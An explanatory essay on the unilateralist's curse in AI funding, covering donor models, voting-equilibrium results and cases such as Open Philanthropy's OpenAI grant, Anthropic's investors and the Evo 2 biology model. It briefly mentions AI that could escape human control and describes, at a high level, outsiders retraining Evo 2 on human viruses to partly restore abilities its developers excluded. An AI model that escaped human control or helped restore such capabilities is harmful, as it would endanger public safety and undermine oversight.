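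According to the same research, Austin was far from the first person to bring rabbits to Australia. Five arrived with the first British settlers in 1788, and historical records list more than 90 importations before 1859. People released at least 30% of these into the wild. Those rabbits were mostly domestic, and they generally died out or stayed where they were. Alves and colleagues argue that Austin's spread because they had wild ancestry and were better adapted to life outdoors, although sheep and cattle farming had also made the land more suitable for rabbits. Seventy years of harmless rabbits would have made his prediction look reasonable. A funder can make the same mistake with an AI model that resembles a dozen harmless ones but differs in a way that makes it harmful.

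The rabbit case is only partial evidence for the unilateralist's curse. It shows that one person's yes can be enough, but the curse also requires other people who could have done the same and decided against it. There is little sign that other landowners considered wild rabbits and refused out of concern for the country. Wild rabbits were hard to get and transport, which may be the main reason nobody had released them before. Austin also wanted something to shoot, whereas the model's actors are trying to serve the common good. One disaster cannot establish how often lone actors do harm, since some have done a great deal of good.

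The example is much stronger evidence that the harm can be hard to undo. In 1950 Australia introduced a deadly rabbit virus from South America, which cut rabbit numbers by more than 90%. Within two years, milder strains had appeared and the rabbits were evolving resistance, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. Rabbits still affect 322 threatened species and cost Australian farming more than A$200 million a year, according to *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release*. More than 160 years of shooting, poisoning and disease have reduced the damage but not ended it.

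### Grants that several funders can share

*Update on Effective Altruism Funds* (2017) reported on the progress of a new service that pooled people's donations and let expert managers choose the grants. In an online forum discussion of the report that year, one commenter welcomed the centralisation because bad projects find a backer more easily when there are more funders. Another replied that the curse does not apply to donations at all, because it arises only when nothing is gained by several people taking the same action. Funders can give a project any amount, and their donations add up, so on this view they are as likely to give too little in total as too much.

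More donors make the funding of a clearly worthwhile charity more accurate, much as more voters improve a majority decision. Suppose each of fifteen donors gives a project $100,000 for every point of value it thinks the project has, and nothing if its estimate is negative. A charity worth +3 should then get $300,000 from each donor, or $4.5 million altogether. A single donor's gift will typically be wrong by about $100,000, a third of the correct amount. Across all fifteen, many of the errors cancel, so the total will typically be wrong by about $390,000, or 9%, and is as likely to be too low as too high.

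Donors' errors do not cancel out when a project is harmful. If its true value is −1, the right total is zero. Donors who recognise the harm give nothing, but they cannot give a negative amount to offset the gifts of donors who overrate the project. The project receives about $125,000 on average from fifteen donors and $250,000 from thirty. Splitting grants into smaller amounts does not change this, because donors can only err by giving too much.

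Applicants also tend to ask for a particular sum. The 2017 update describes a request for $50,000 to start the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which would support researchers working on threats to human survival. Nick Beckstead, who managed the service's Long-Term Future Fund, thought it was a good idea and gave all the money the fund then had, $14,838. Other donors supplied the rest, so several funders shared the grant, but the total was still the sum requested. If a project is harmful, a cautious funder who gives less than the applicant wants doesn't shrink its budget if a more enthusiastic one makes up the difference.

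Someone else in the discussion defended the curse with a different example, in which one charity is known to do 1 unit of good per dollar and a hundred uncertain ones each really do 0.1. Each donor is likely to overrate at least one of the hundred enough to give to it instead. The objector answered that this is the *optimizer's curse*, in which the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than expected. He was right that this is a separate problem, since someone who was the only donor would make the same mistake. The example also involves no harmful project, only money that could have done more good elsewhere.

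For harmful projects, the cost of setting off the harm and whether one funder can afford it matter more. Suppose a project worth −1 needs $2 million to have any effect, and each of fifteen donors can give at most $200,000. At least ten would have to say yes, and the chance of that is about one in 70,000. The objector's conclusion is then nearly correct, because the project needs broad support to get started. If each of the fifteen can pay the full $2 million alone, the chance that the project is funded goes back up to 92.5%.

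The danger is even greater when a small part of the budget is enough to cause harm. If the virology engineers could train and release a cruder but still dangerous model for $200,000, a cautious first grant meant only to test the idea could cover the full cost. Once the model was on the internet, the other fourteen donors could not undo its release by refusing further funding.

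## Funders who correct for being the most optimistic

The fifteenth foundation funded the virology model on an estimate of +3. It could first have asked what the model would probably be worth if every other foundation turned it down. Its decision matters only in that case, because the model would go online anyway if any other foundation funded it. Fourteen refusals would be strong evidence against the project, so the foundation should want an estimate well above +3 before funding it. Bidders in an auction make the same kind of correction when they shade their bids. If every funder did this, the argument's fifth premise, that each funder acts on its own estimate, would be false.

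### How high the bar should be

Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much more demanding a funder should be. They assume that the true values of proposals follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so half of all proposals are harmful. Each funder's estimate of a proposal's value contains an independent error of the same typical size. The funders know all this but don't communicate, and they all say yes only if their estimate reaches the same threshold. The threshold that does the most good is 0 for a lone funder, 0.54 for two funders and 1 for four.

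To see where 0.54 comes from, suppose a funder's estimate is exactly 0.54. Based on that estimate alone, the project's expected true value is 0.27, because under these assumptions half of any estimate is error on average. But the funder's yes matters only if the other funder's estimate is below 0.54, and in those cases the other estimate averages −0.54. The two estimates cancel out, so the project is worth nothing on average and the funder is indifferent between yes and no. With any lower estimate, saying yes would do harm on average.

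When four funders raise their threshold from 0 to 1, the chance that a project worth −1 gets funded falls from 50% to 9%. For a project worth +1, the chance falls only from 99.9% to 94%. The same method gives a threshold of about 1.7 for fifteen funders.

| Funders | Threshold | Project worth −1 approved, no correction | Project worth −1 approved, with threshold | Project worth +1 approved, with threshold |
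|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 93.8% |
| 15 | 1.7 | 92.5% | 5.1% | 98.4% |

If funders set the right thresholds, adding more of them makes both kinds of error rarer. A lone funder achieves 71% of the good it could do if it knew every project's true value. Fifteen funders achieve 28% if they ignore the curse and 88% if they correct for it. In this model, then, having many funders is harmful only if they don't correct for the curse.

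Among good projects, the threshold mostly hurts those that are only modestly good. With four funders, it cuts the chance of approval for a project worth +0.5 from 99% to 77%. The virology model would have fallen well short of the threshold. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 10 on its scale, even the two-funder threshold is 5.4, and the fifteenth foundation's estimate was only 3.

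### Why acting on one's own view is not an equilibrium

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Stuart Armstrong proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (2012) that when identical, well-meaning actors can't communicate, the best strategy for them all to share is always an equilibrium. So if the other three funders use a threshold of 1, the fourth can't improve the result by using a different one.

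Approving whatever looks good is usually not an equilibrium. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* proves this in a simpler model about scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery, and the proof also applies to funders. A project is equally likely to be good or bad, and funding a bad project is as harmful as failing to fund a good one. Each of n funders gets a favourable or unfavourable impression of the project, which is correct with probability p, between one half and 1.

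Suppose every funder approves exactly when its impression is favourable, and consider one with a favourable impression. Its choice matters only if the other n − 1 funders decline, which means that their impressions were all unfavourable. Its own impression cancels out one of theirs, leaving n − 2 unfavourable ones. The chance that the project is good is then

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2)).

With at least three funders, this probability is always below one half. If impressions are 75% accurate, it is 10% with four funders and less than one in a million with fifteen. The funder should therefore decline despite its favourable impression, so the assumed strategy is not an equilibrium.

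The proof adapts *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror with doubts may reason that the others probably know better. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that larger juries can therefore be more likely to convict an innocent person. In one-approval funding, rejecting a project corresponds to convicting, because funders must be unanimous to stop it.

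Each funder should act on a favourable impression only some of the time. If they all always declined, nobody could learn anything about the project from their refusals, and a funder with a favourable impression would be right to go ahead. With fifteen funders whose impressions are 75% accurate, the right frequency is about 15%. At that rate, a project that one funder views favourably and the other fourteen refuse is equally likely to be good or bad.

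This equilibrium is fragile. Armstrong's proof implies that one funder could start acting on every favourable impression without worsening the expected result. But if all fifteen did, they would approve 99% of bad projects.

### Why errors can persist with any number of funders

Even if all fifteen funders follow the 15% rule, at least one of them approves a bad project 43% of the time, and they all pass up a good one 18% of the time. Overall, they are wrong about 30% of projects, while a single funder deciding for everyone would be wrong about 25%. Armstrong notes that actors might do better if they could take different roles, and in this case they would.

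Adding more funders barely changes the result. As their number grows, each funder acts on a favourable impression less often, so the average number of approvals settles at about 0.55 for a bad project and 1.65 for a good one. These averages are so small that the outcome often depends on chance, and even with unlimited funders, 42% of bad projects go ahead and 19% of good ones do not. The funders have plenty of information between them, but most of it never affects the decision because those with favourable impressions usually don't approve the project.

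Stricter funders finance fewer bad projects but miss more good ones. Suppose funders want to be 70% sure that a project is good, rather than 50%, because they consider approving a bad project more than twice as bad as missing a good one. With unlimited funders, the share of bad projects that go ahead falls from 42% to 12%, but the share of good projects missed rises from 19% to 69%.

These results look much worse than the ones in the table because every favourable impression in the model is equally weak evidence. Real funders can be mildly or strongly impressed. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) studies jurors whose evidence varies in strength, and mentions company boards considering an investment as another application. Each juror votes according to whether their evidence passes a cutoff, and doesn't need to randomise. As the jury grows, the chance of a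 wrong verdict falls towards zero under any rule that requires a fixed share of the votes short of unanimity. Under unanimity, errors persist if, for example, no juror can become almost certain either way.

Bostrom and colleagues' bell curve allows such near-certainty, since a funder occasionally gets an estimate high enough to outweigh any number of refusals. That much confidence seems unlikely for a new kind of AI hazard. Reading the virology proposal ten times would not tell a foundation how many people might misuse the model. The table therefore probably overstates what careful funders could achieve without talking to each other.

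### What a real funder would need to know

To choose a threshold, a funder needs to know roughly how many others could finance the project. Its price is a useful guide, since cheaper projects have more possible backers. A rough estimate is enough, because going from four funders to fifteen raises the threshold only from 1 to 1.7. It is a more serious mistake to assume that fifteen funders would consider a project when only one would.

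The funder also needs to know whether the others have seen the proposal or will see it. A foundation that has never heard of the virology model has not judged it harmful, but its likely answer still matters if the engineers plan to approach it next. Even the first foundation they ask should consider what the other fourteen would say, because its approval makes a difference only if all of them would decline. The first foundation doesn't need to make this correction if the engineers would give up after one refusal.

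The hardest thing to know is how the other funders decide. The threshold of 1 for four funders assumes that the other three use it too, so a refusal means that their estimates were below 1. If they instead approve everything they rate above zero, their refusals are stronger evidence of harm, and the fourth funder should require an estimate of about 2.5. Its caution would not achieve much, since at least one of the other three would still approve a project worth −1 about 40% of the time. If the others decline for unrelated reasons, such as a policy of funding only universities, their refusals are not evidence of harm.

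Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make this correction, because human reasoning is limited and funders can seldom express a project's value as a single number. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, cites evidence that people in policy, AI research, medicine and law do not correct by default. Bidders in laboratory auctions often fail at the same kind of reasoning.

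Funders may find it hard to correct for being the most optimistic partly because they have to imagine the other funders' refusals. Cohen and Li (2022) model people who learn from events they observe but ignore what they could infer from hypothetical ones. A grant officer like this would become more cautious after hearing that fourteen foundations had declined a project, but not after being asked to suppose that they had.

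The digital minds essay suggests simpler habits. Before acting, an organisation can ask whether others have probably had the same idea and, if so, why they didn't act on it. If it cannot consult them, it can require more confidence or a higher expected benefit than usual, although the essay acknowledges that this advice does not specify how much more. An organisation can also ask staff and outsiders to look for flaws in its plan, which reduces its own errors whatever the others do.

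### When other safeguards already exist

A funder may not need to correct if somebody else will stop a harmful project later. Armstrong (2016) accepts Bostrom and colleagues' argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, but thinks institutions often keep the problem under control. His example is a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug and warns of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to find such dangers. Similarly, most new businesses fail, but society benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that the majority thinks are worthless.

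Armstrong sees the greatest need for correction in three areas. The first is small chances of extreme harm, where data is scarce, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different estimates. The second is badly regulated activities, such as the sale of leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments could do little about pollution. The third is new technology, which regulators have seldom prepared for. He places future AI in all three areas but explicitly excludes the AI of 2016.

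How much a funder should correct depends on whether others can still stop the project after it is funded. A grant to test a drug in patients leads to further reviews, so a foundation that also applied the full correction could block useful work for little gain in safety. Nobody could recall the virology model once it was online, so a foundation considering that project should correct fully.

### Holding back too much

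A lone funder that wrongly believes fourteen others are assessing the same projects would use a threshold of 1.7 when it should use zero. It would then approve only 24% of projects worth +1, compared with 84% without the correction, and lose about half the good it could have done. Four funders making the same mistake would together approve 67% of such projects, compared with 94% at the correct threshold. The most extreme mistake is to treat the others' refusals as always decisive. If every funder reasons this way, even the best project gets nothing, and each funder may take the others' inaction as confirmation that it was right.

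*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already hold back too much, because they go along with the majority, stay loyal to friends, and fear losing money or promotion if they dissent. It argues that Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, under which people who can act alone should hold back enough to cancel the curse, would add to those pressures. It cites people who did good by defying such pressures, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It recommends arguing about the specific harms of an action instead of appealing to a general rule of caution.

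Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed releasing them, so if he had followed an imaginary vote among them, he would have stayed silent. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the right electorate might include outsiders, and that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also concede that the correction would make matters worse in a group that already discourages independent action too strongly.

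The objection is strongest for ordinary projects, where a failure wastes money and a success can be valuable, and weaker for the virology model. According to the essay, well-meaning people acting alone are a minor problem in fields needing special caution, such as weapons technology, because the dangers there are already widely understood. But the foundations disagree about how dangerous the virology model is, and the fifteenth would fund it in good faith. Arguing about specific harms would help only if that foundation heard the arguments that persuaded the other fourteen to decline.

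## Which AI projects one funder can set going

The virology engineers need $2 million, which one willing foundation could provide. Anthropic raised nearly $120 billion from its share listing and the private sale alongside it, far more than any foundation could have supplied alone. Whether one funder is enough to start an AI project therefore depends mostly on what the project costs. The damage that funding a project by mistake can do also depends on whether anyone can reverse the project afterwards.

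### Cost and reversibility

The costs in this table are rough orders of magnitude, and real projects vary widely.

| Project | Cost | Backers needed | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting a dangerous dataset or a modified copy of an existing model | Thousands of dollars upwards | One, or none | No |
| Training a biology model and releasing it for download | Millions | One | No |
| Developing and publishing a cheaper training method | Hundreds of thousands to millions | One | No |
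| Running a risky tool on the developer's own servers | Millions | One | Yes, by switching it off |
| Starting an AI company | Millions to hundreds of millions | One to a handful | Partly, while it still needs money |
| Running a frontier laboratory | Billions, over many rounds | Many | Only if most later investors refuse |

A project's cost doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. The virology engineers could keep their model on their own computers and let approved laboratories send it questions. Training would cost about as much, but the engineers could shut the model down if it proved dangerous. A funder unsure about the project could therefore remove much of the risk by funding only the hosted version.

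A frontier laboratory, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, has to raise money repeatedly. This protects against harm less than it seems to, and much less than requiring several funders to back the company in the same round. In the earlier model, each of fifteen funders has a 15.9% chance of approving a project worth −1. Suppose a harmful company needs one of them to approve it in each of six rounds, and they judge it afresh each time. It gets through a single round 92.5% of the time and through all six 63% of the time. If every round needed five of the fifteen, it would get through a single round only 7.5% of the time and through all six less than once in five million attempts.

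Real investors provide even less protection than this, because they judge a company by its likely profits, and each successful round reassures the next investor. Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors, and none of the venture firms owns more than 5%, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. The company needed many investors, but by the later rounds it probably didn't need any particular one.

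### What would have happened anyway

A grant's *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If another foundation would have paid for the virology model the following week, the fifteenth foundation's grant only brought it forward by a week. If nobody else would ever have paid, the grant caused all of the model's benefit or harm.

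The same model gives a rough estimate of how often one funder's refusal stops a harmful project. If a project is worth −1, at least one of the other fourteen funders approves it 91% of the time, so the fifteenth funder's refusal stops it only 9% of the time. If it is worth −2, at least one of the others approves it 28% of the time, so the refusal stops it 72% of the time. Mistakenly approving the worse project therefore does about sixteen times as much expected harm, partly because the project is twice as harmful but mainly because the other funders are much less likely to approve it.

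Funders can use this reasoning as an excuse. If all fifteen approve a harmful project because each is sure another would, each can truthfully say that its money made little difference, even though together they caused the harm. Estimating counterfactual impact helps a funder decide where its caution has the most effect, but a group of funders also has to consider what would happen if they all refused.

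A philanthropic funder's caution has the least effect on projects that promise large profits. The investment firm Iconiq alone has put more than $6 billion into Anthropic since 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, which is nearly four times what donors will give to all AI safety nonprofits in 2026. If a foundation declined to invest in such a company, others would supply the money within days. Its refusal matters more for a free dataset that nobody can sell, or for a young organisation whose commercial value is not yet obvious.

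### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory a little over a year old. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, so it did not obviously need a foundation's help.

In its public explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI and influencing how the laboratory approached safety and governance, rather than from the money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the seat was meant to help with governance "at a crucial early time".

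The explanation also disclosed personal ties. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. These ties may have given the foundation unusually good information about OpenAI, but they may also have made it favour the laboratory more than it otherwise would have. An outsider cannot easily tell how large each effect was.

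Critics think the grant helped a laboratory that sped up AI progress and drew more hype to the field, leaving less time to prepare. Karnofsky acknowledged in the same interview that some people consider OpenAI harmful to the world for this reason. Some critics also object that support from a well-known safety funder made OpenAI look more trustworthy to recruits and other donors.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was a larger share of OpenAI's funding than the $1 billion in pledges suggested. According to OpenAI, its nonprofit received about $130 million in donations, so the grant made up about 23% of them. But in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, about 33 times the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy could not have prevented that growth by refusing more money in 2019. Refusing the grant in 2017 might have slowed OpenAI down, but that depends on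 whether other donors would have made up the difference, which nobody can now check.

The influence that Open Philanthropy wanted did not last. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the directors, including Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Supporters of the grant can answer that a few years of influence over a leading laboratory were worth gambling $30 million on, even though the gamble failed. Others think faster progress in AI has been good for the world, and they can count the grant's contribution to that progress, which its critics regret, as a success.

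### Training models with human feedback

Three months after the grant, researchers at OpenAI and the AI company DeepMind published a method that has become a standard example of safety research with commercial uses. Christiano was the paper's first author and Dario Amodei its last. Open Philanthropy's grant was general support, so nobody can trace particular dollars to the work.

The method is now called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It addresses the safety problem that people often can't write down exactly what they want a machine to do. In the 2017 experiments, a person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A second program learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised whatever that program scored highly. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the simulated robot could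 do a backflip that nobody had defined in code.

OpenAI later applied the same idea to language models. In 2022, human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training made the model better at following instructions and also a much better product. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which it launched that November.

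In a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended the research as a necessary first step, because simple supervision has to work before researchers can study the harder problem of supervising machines that know more than they do. He also thought the research contributed little to the industry's growth, since companies could have got much of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate examples of good answers. Holding the method back, he argued, would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more sudden jump when somebody used it.

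Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where safety researchers debated the essay, disagreed about the size of the effect. He thought the method had done a lot to make ChatGPT succeed, and that ChatGPT's success had brought in investment and set off a race between companies. The two men disagreed about how soon a product of similar quality would have appeared without the safety researchers' work. ChatGPT's popularity alone is not enough to resolve this, because a version trained by imitation might have been nearly as popular a few months later.

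Funders can agree on how much a project would speed up AI and still disagree about whether it is harmful, so more research on the size of the speed-up would not always settle the matter. Suppose two funders assess a new training method. Both value its safety benefit at +3 and expect it to bring advanced AI forward by a month. One values that speed-up at −5, because the world needs time to prepare, and arrives at −2 overall. The other values it at +2, because of the diseases AI may cure, and arrives at +5.

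The model behind the unilateralist's curse treats differences in how funders rate a project as errors in estimating its one true value. This works if the funders share a goal but disagree about facts, such as how likely AI is to escape human control. If they have different goals, the funder who rates the project highest still determines whether it gets financed, because one approval is enough, but calling that funder mistaken assumes that someone else's values are right.

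### The first investors in Anthropic

Several OpenAI researchers, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. That May, Anthropic announced a first funding round of $124 million. It was led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on threats to human survival. Dustin Moskovitz also invested.

The second round, in April 2022, was closer to a one-approval decision. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, provided about $500 million of the $580 million, or about 70% of the total raised in both rounds. Bankman-Fried was then a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and takes AI risk seriously. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers,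 but Anthropic kept the original investment.

The case for investing in Anthropic was that other companies would build powerful AI anyway, so it was better for people who worried about the dangers to be among the leaders. They could do safety research on the most capable models and set an example for the rest of the industry. Tallinn told the news site Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that it was also a form of proliferation. Some early supporters also believed Anthropic would stay behind the leading models and not push the field forward. People still dispute whether the company promised this or merely allowed others to think so.

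It is hard to say what would have happened if these safety-minded investors had refused, but the founders could probably still have started a company. It might have been smaller in its first two years and under more commercial pressure. Venture firms were already backing AI laboratories, though with smaller sums. Cohere raised $40 million in September 2021, and Adept raised $65 million in April 2022. Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic soon after FTX collapsed. Today Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are worth about $316 billion combined, by Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, so a refusal from Tallinn would no longer make a difference.

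On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which publicly declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its signatories object that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, which could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first." The organisers accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, of dropping in February its unilateral commitments to pause development, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

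The list of names is a poor guide to whether the early investments were a mistake. It includes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. If Tallinn's money made AI arrive sooner, Elmore would presumably see that as a harm and Verdon as a benefit. They can agree that Anthropic is misleading people about safety and still disagree about whether it is good for Anthropic to move faster. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre also signed, although they founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn.

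Anthropic's case depends on how it behaves under pressure. At the listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe and under human control. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) shows that he was responding to worries about shareholders, not to the statement. In an essay that September, he had described a "middle way" between refusing to build AI, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and building it too fast, which would be reckless.

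Anthropic also has a safeguard that ordinary companies lack: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors. The founders and shareholders can dissolve the trust only if all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute about delaying a model. The early investors cannot prevent that by asking for their money back.

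Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, attacks the argument that a safer developer should join the race because it cannot stop the others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2026), he says he has no confident answer about whether joining is ever right. But he thinks anyone who joins has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that made racing seem necessary. By that standard, an investor in Anthropic should ask how hard the company works to slow everyone down, as well as whether it is safer than its rivals.

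The evidence on that is mixed. Amodei has publicly called for slower development, but Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with a relatively strong, though inadequate, safety culture and with bold stands that required real sacrifice. He thinks people's judgment of Anthropic depends on how hard they expect it to be to make AI safe. If care and competence are enough, Anthropic looks like a good bet. If the problem is much harder, he thinks things look grim for everyone, and a 2021 investment to put careful people in charge may have achieved very little.

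The investments may also have affected later grants. Transformer reports that Elmore has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her organisation, PauseAI US, because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. This is her interpretation, and a funder could reject PauseAI US because it thinks a pause is unwise. But a major grantmaker that was an early backer of an AI company has money or relationships at stake when it judges that company's critics.

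### Start-ups that aim to automate work

Three researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize in April 2025. Its stated goal is to automate all work, an outcome many people fear. The founders pointed out that the world pays about $60 trillion a year in wages, and they expect automation to bring enormous growth and cheaper goods. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practise office tasks, and it sells these to AI developers.

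Its announced backers were mostly individuals, including the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, and Dwarkesh Patel. The founders did not announce how much they had raised, but several of these backers could each have paid for a small software company alone. At that stage, one funder can be enough to start an AI company, much as one can be enough for the virology model.

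Critics objected to the goal, since most people live on their wages and have no guarantee of a share in the new wealth. Some people in AI safety were also angry because of the founders' backgrounds. Besiroglu had helped found Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends and got much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Donors had paid for research to help the world prepare for advanced AI, and some of the people who did it were now using their expertise to speed AI up. This suggests that a funder can help start a project that speeds up AI capabilities several years before anybody proposes it. It doesn't make the original grants harmful, because Epoch's research remained public and useful to people on every side.

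The founders argue in their 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written* that full automation will come whatever any one group does, because competition pushes everybody towards useful technology. In their view, people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. If they are right, their backers have done little harm but also little good, since the growth would have come anyway. An investor who claims credit for bringing prosperity a month sooner must also accept responsibility for leaving a month less to prepare workers for losing their jobs.

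Companies with similar ambitions can raise larger sums. Ricursive Intelligence, which two former Google researchers founded in 2025, uses AI to design the chips used to train AI, so that each could improve the other. It raised $35 million in a first round led by the venture firm Sequoia, then another $300 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $4 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed. Lightspeed had also led a $3.5 billion round for Anthropic in March 2025. A foundation that considered such a company dangerous would achieve very little by declining to support it, because investors like these are available.

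### Biology models that anyone can download

Foundations have more influence over projects that spread hazards, because a free biology model earns its maker no direct income. Evo 2, released in February 2025, is a leading example. It was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and can predict the effects of mutations or write new sequences. Its developers published the model, code and training data, so anyone can copy and modify them.

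The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre in California, developed Evo 2 with the chipmaker Nvidia and several universities. Arc began in 2021 with $650 million in commitments from donors including the brothers Patrick and John Collison and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Nvidia supplied more than 2,000 of its chips for several months through its cloud service. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, three months of use would cost about $9 million, which a single rich donor could easily afford.

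Arc's donors had committed their money more than three years before Evo 2 came out. In effect, they funded an institution and let its scientists choose the projects. Donors often support research this way because scientists usually know better which projects are promising. But a donor can then end up funding a model they have never assessed.

As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. Arc presented this as the research team's decision, made with advice from a Stanford specialist, and not as a donor's condition. The team also checked that the model performed poorly on the excluded viruses. The training data did include viruses that infect only bacteria, which are useful in medicine. In September 2025 researchers at Arc and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to design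 complete genomes for such viruses, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. The work could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but it also made people worry about what a model trained on human viruses might do.

Leaving data out of a model's training offers limited protection once the model is public. Black and colleagues tested this in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) by training Evo 2 further on 110 viruses that infect people. The modified model became better at predicting human viruses it had not encountered. It also showed a slight ability to recognise mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This falls far short of designing a weapon, but it shows that outsiders can partly restore abilities the developers tried to leave out.

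One funder might reasonably conclude that Evo 2's medical benefits far outweigh the risk from such a weak ability, and that refusing to fund it would have led to deaths. Another might reasonably worry less about Evo 2 than about its successors, since a stronger model could need only a little extra training to become dangerous. That training uses far less computing power than building the original model. Arc's care in choosing the data therefore does not prevent the next funder from paying to add the missing viruses, for a small fraction of what Evo 2 cost.

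## Whether funders decide independently and rejected projects find another backer

The 92.5% chance that at least one of fifteen funders approves a project worth −1 depends on their errors being independent. But two foundations that read the same reports and consult the same virologist will often make the same mistake. The *correlation* between their errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

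Suppose the correlation is 0.5 for every pair of funders. This would happen if half the variation in each funder's errors came from something they all share, such as a misleading report, and the other half from its own judgment. The chance that at least one of them approves the project is then much lower:

| Funders | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 41% |
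| 15 | 92.5% | 61% |
| 30 | 99.4% | 71% |

Fifteen funders with these partly shared errors are about as likely to approve the project as five or six independent ones. A sixteenth funder who shares the others' errors to the same degree adds only 1 percentage point to the chance of approval, while one whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds 6. People who want more funders usually want fresh opinions, but a new funder who judges differently from the others is also the most likely to back a harmful project they rejected.

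When funders share errors, each still approves the project 15.9% of the time, but their wrong approvals tend to come together. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that most of the fifteen funders approve the project is about 9%, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors are independent. A donor who asked other funders for second opinions could then hear mostly encouragement.

### Where shared errors come from

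Funders can share an adviser without realising it. If five large donors all rely on the same expert in a specialised field, their decisions reflect something close to one opinion. EA Funds, where expert managers choose grants for other donors, sets no minimum number of experts to consult. Its managers have said that they ask nobody about clear cases and sometimes five or more people about difficult ones. Whether this advice adds much independent judgement depends on whether other foundations consult the same people.

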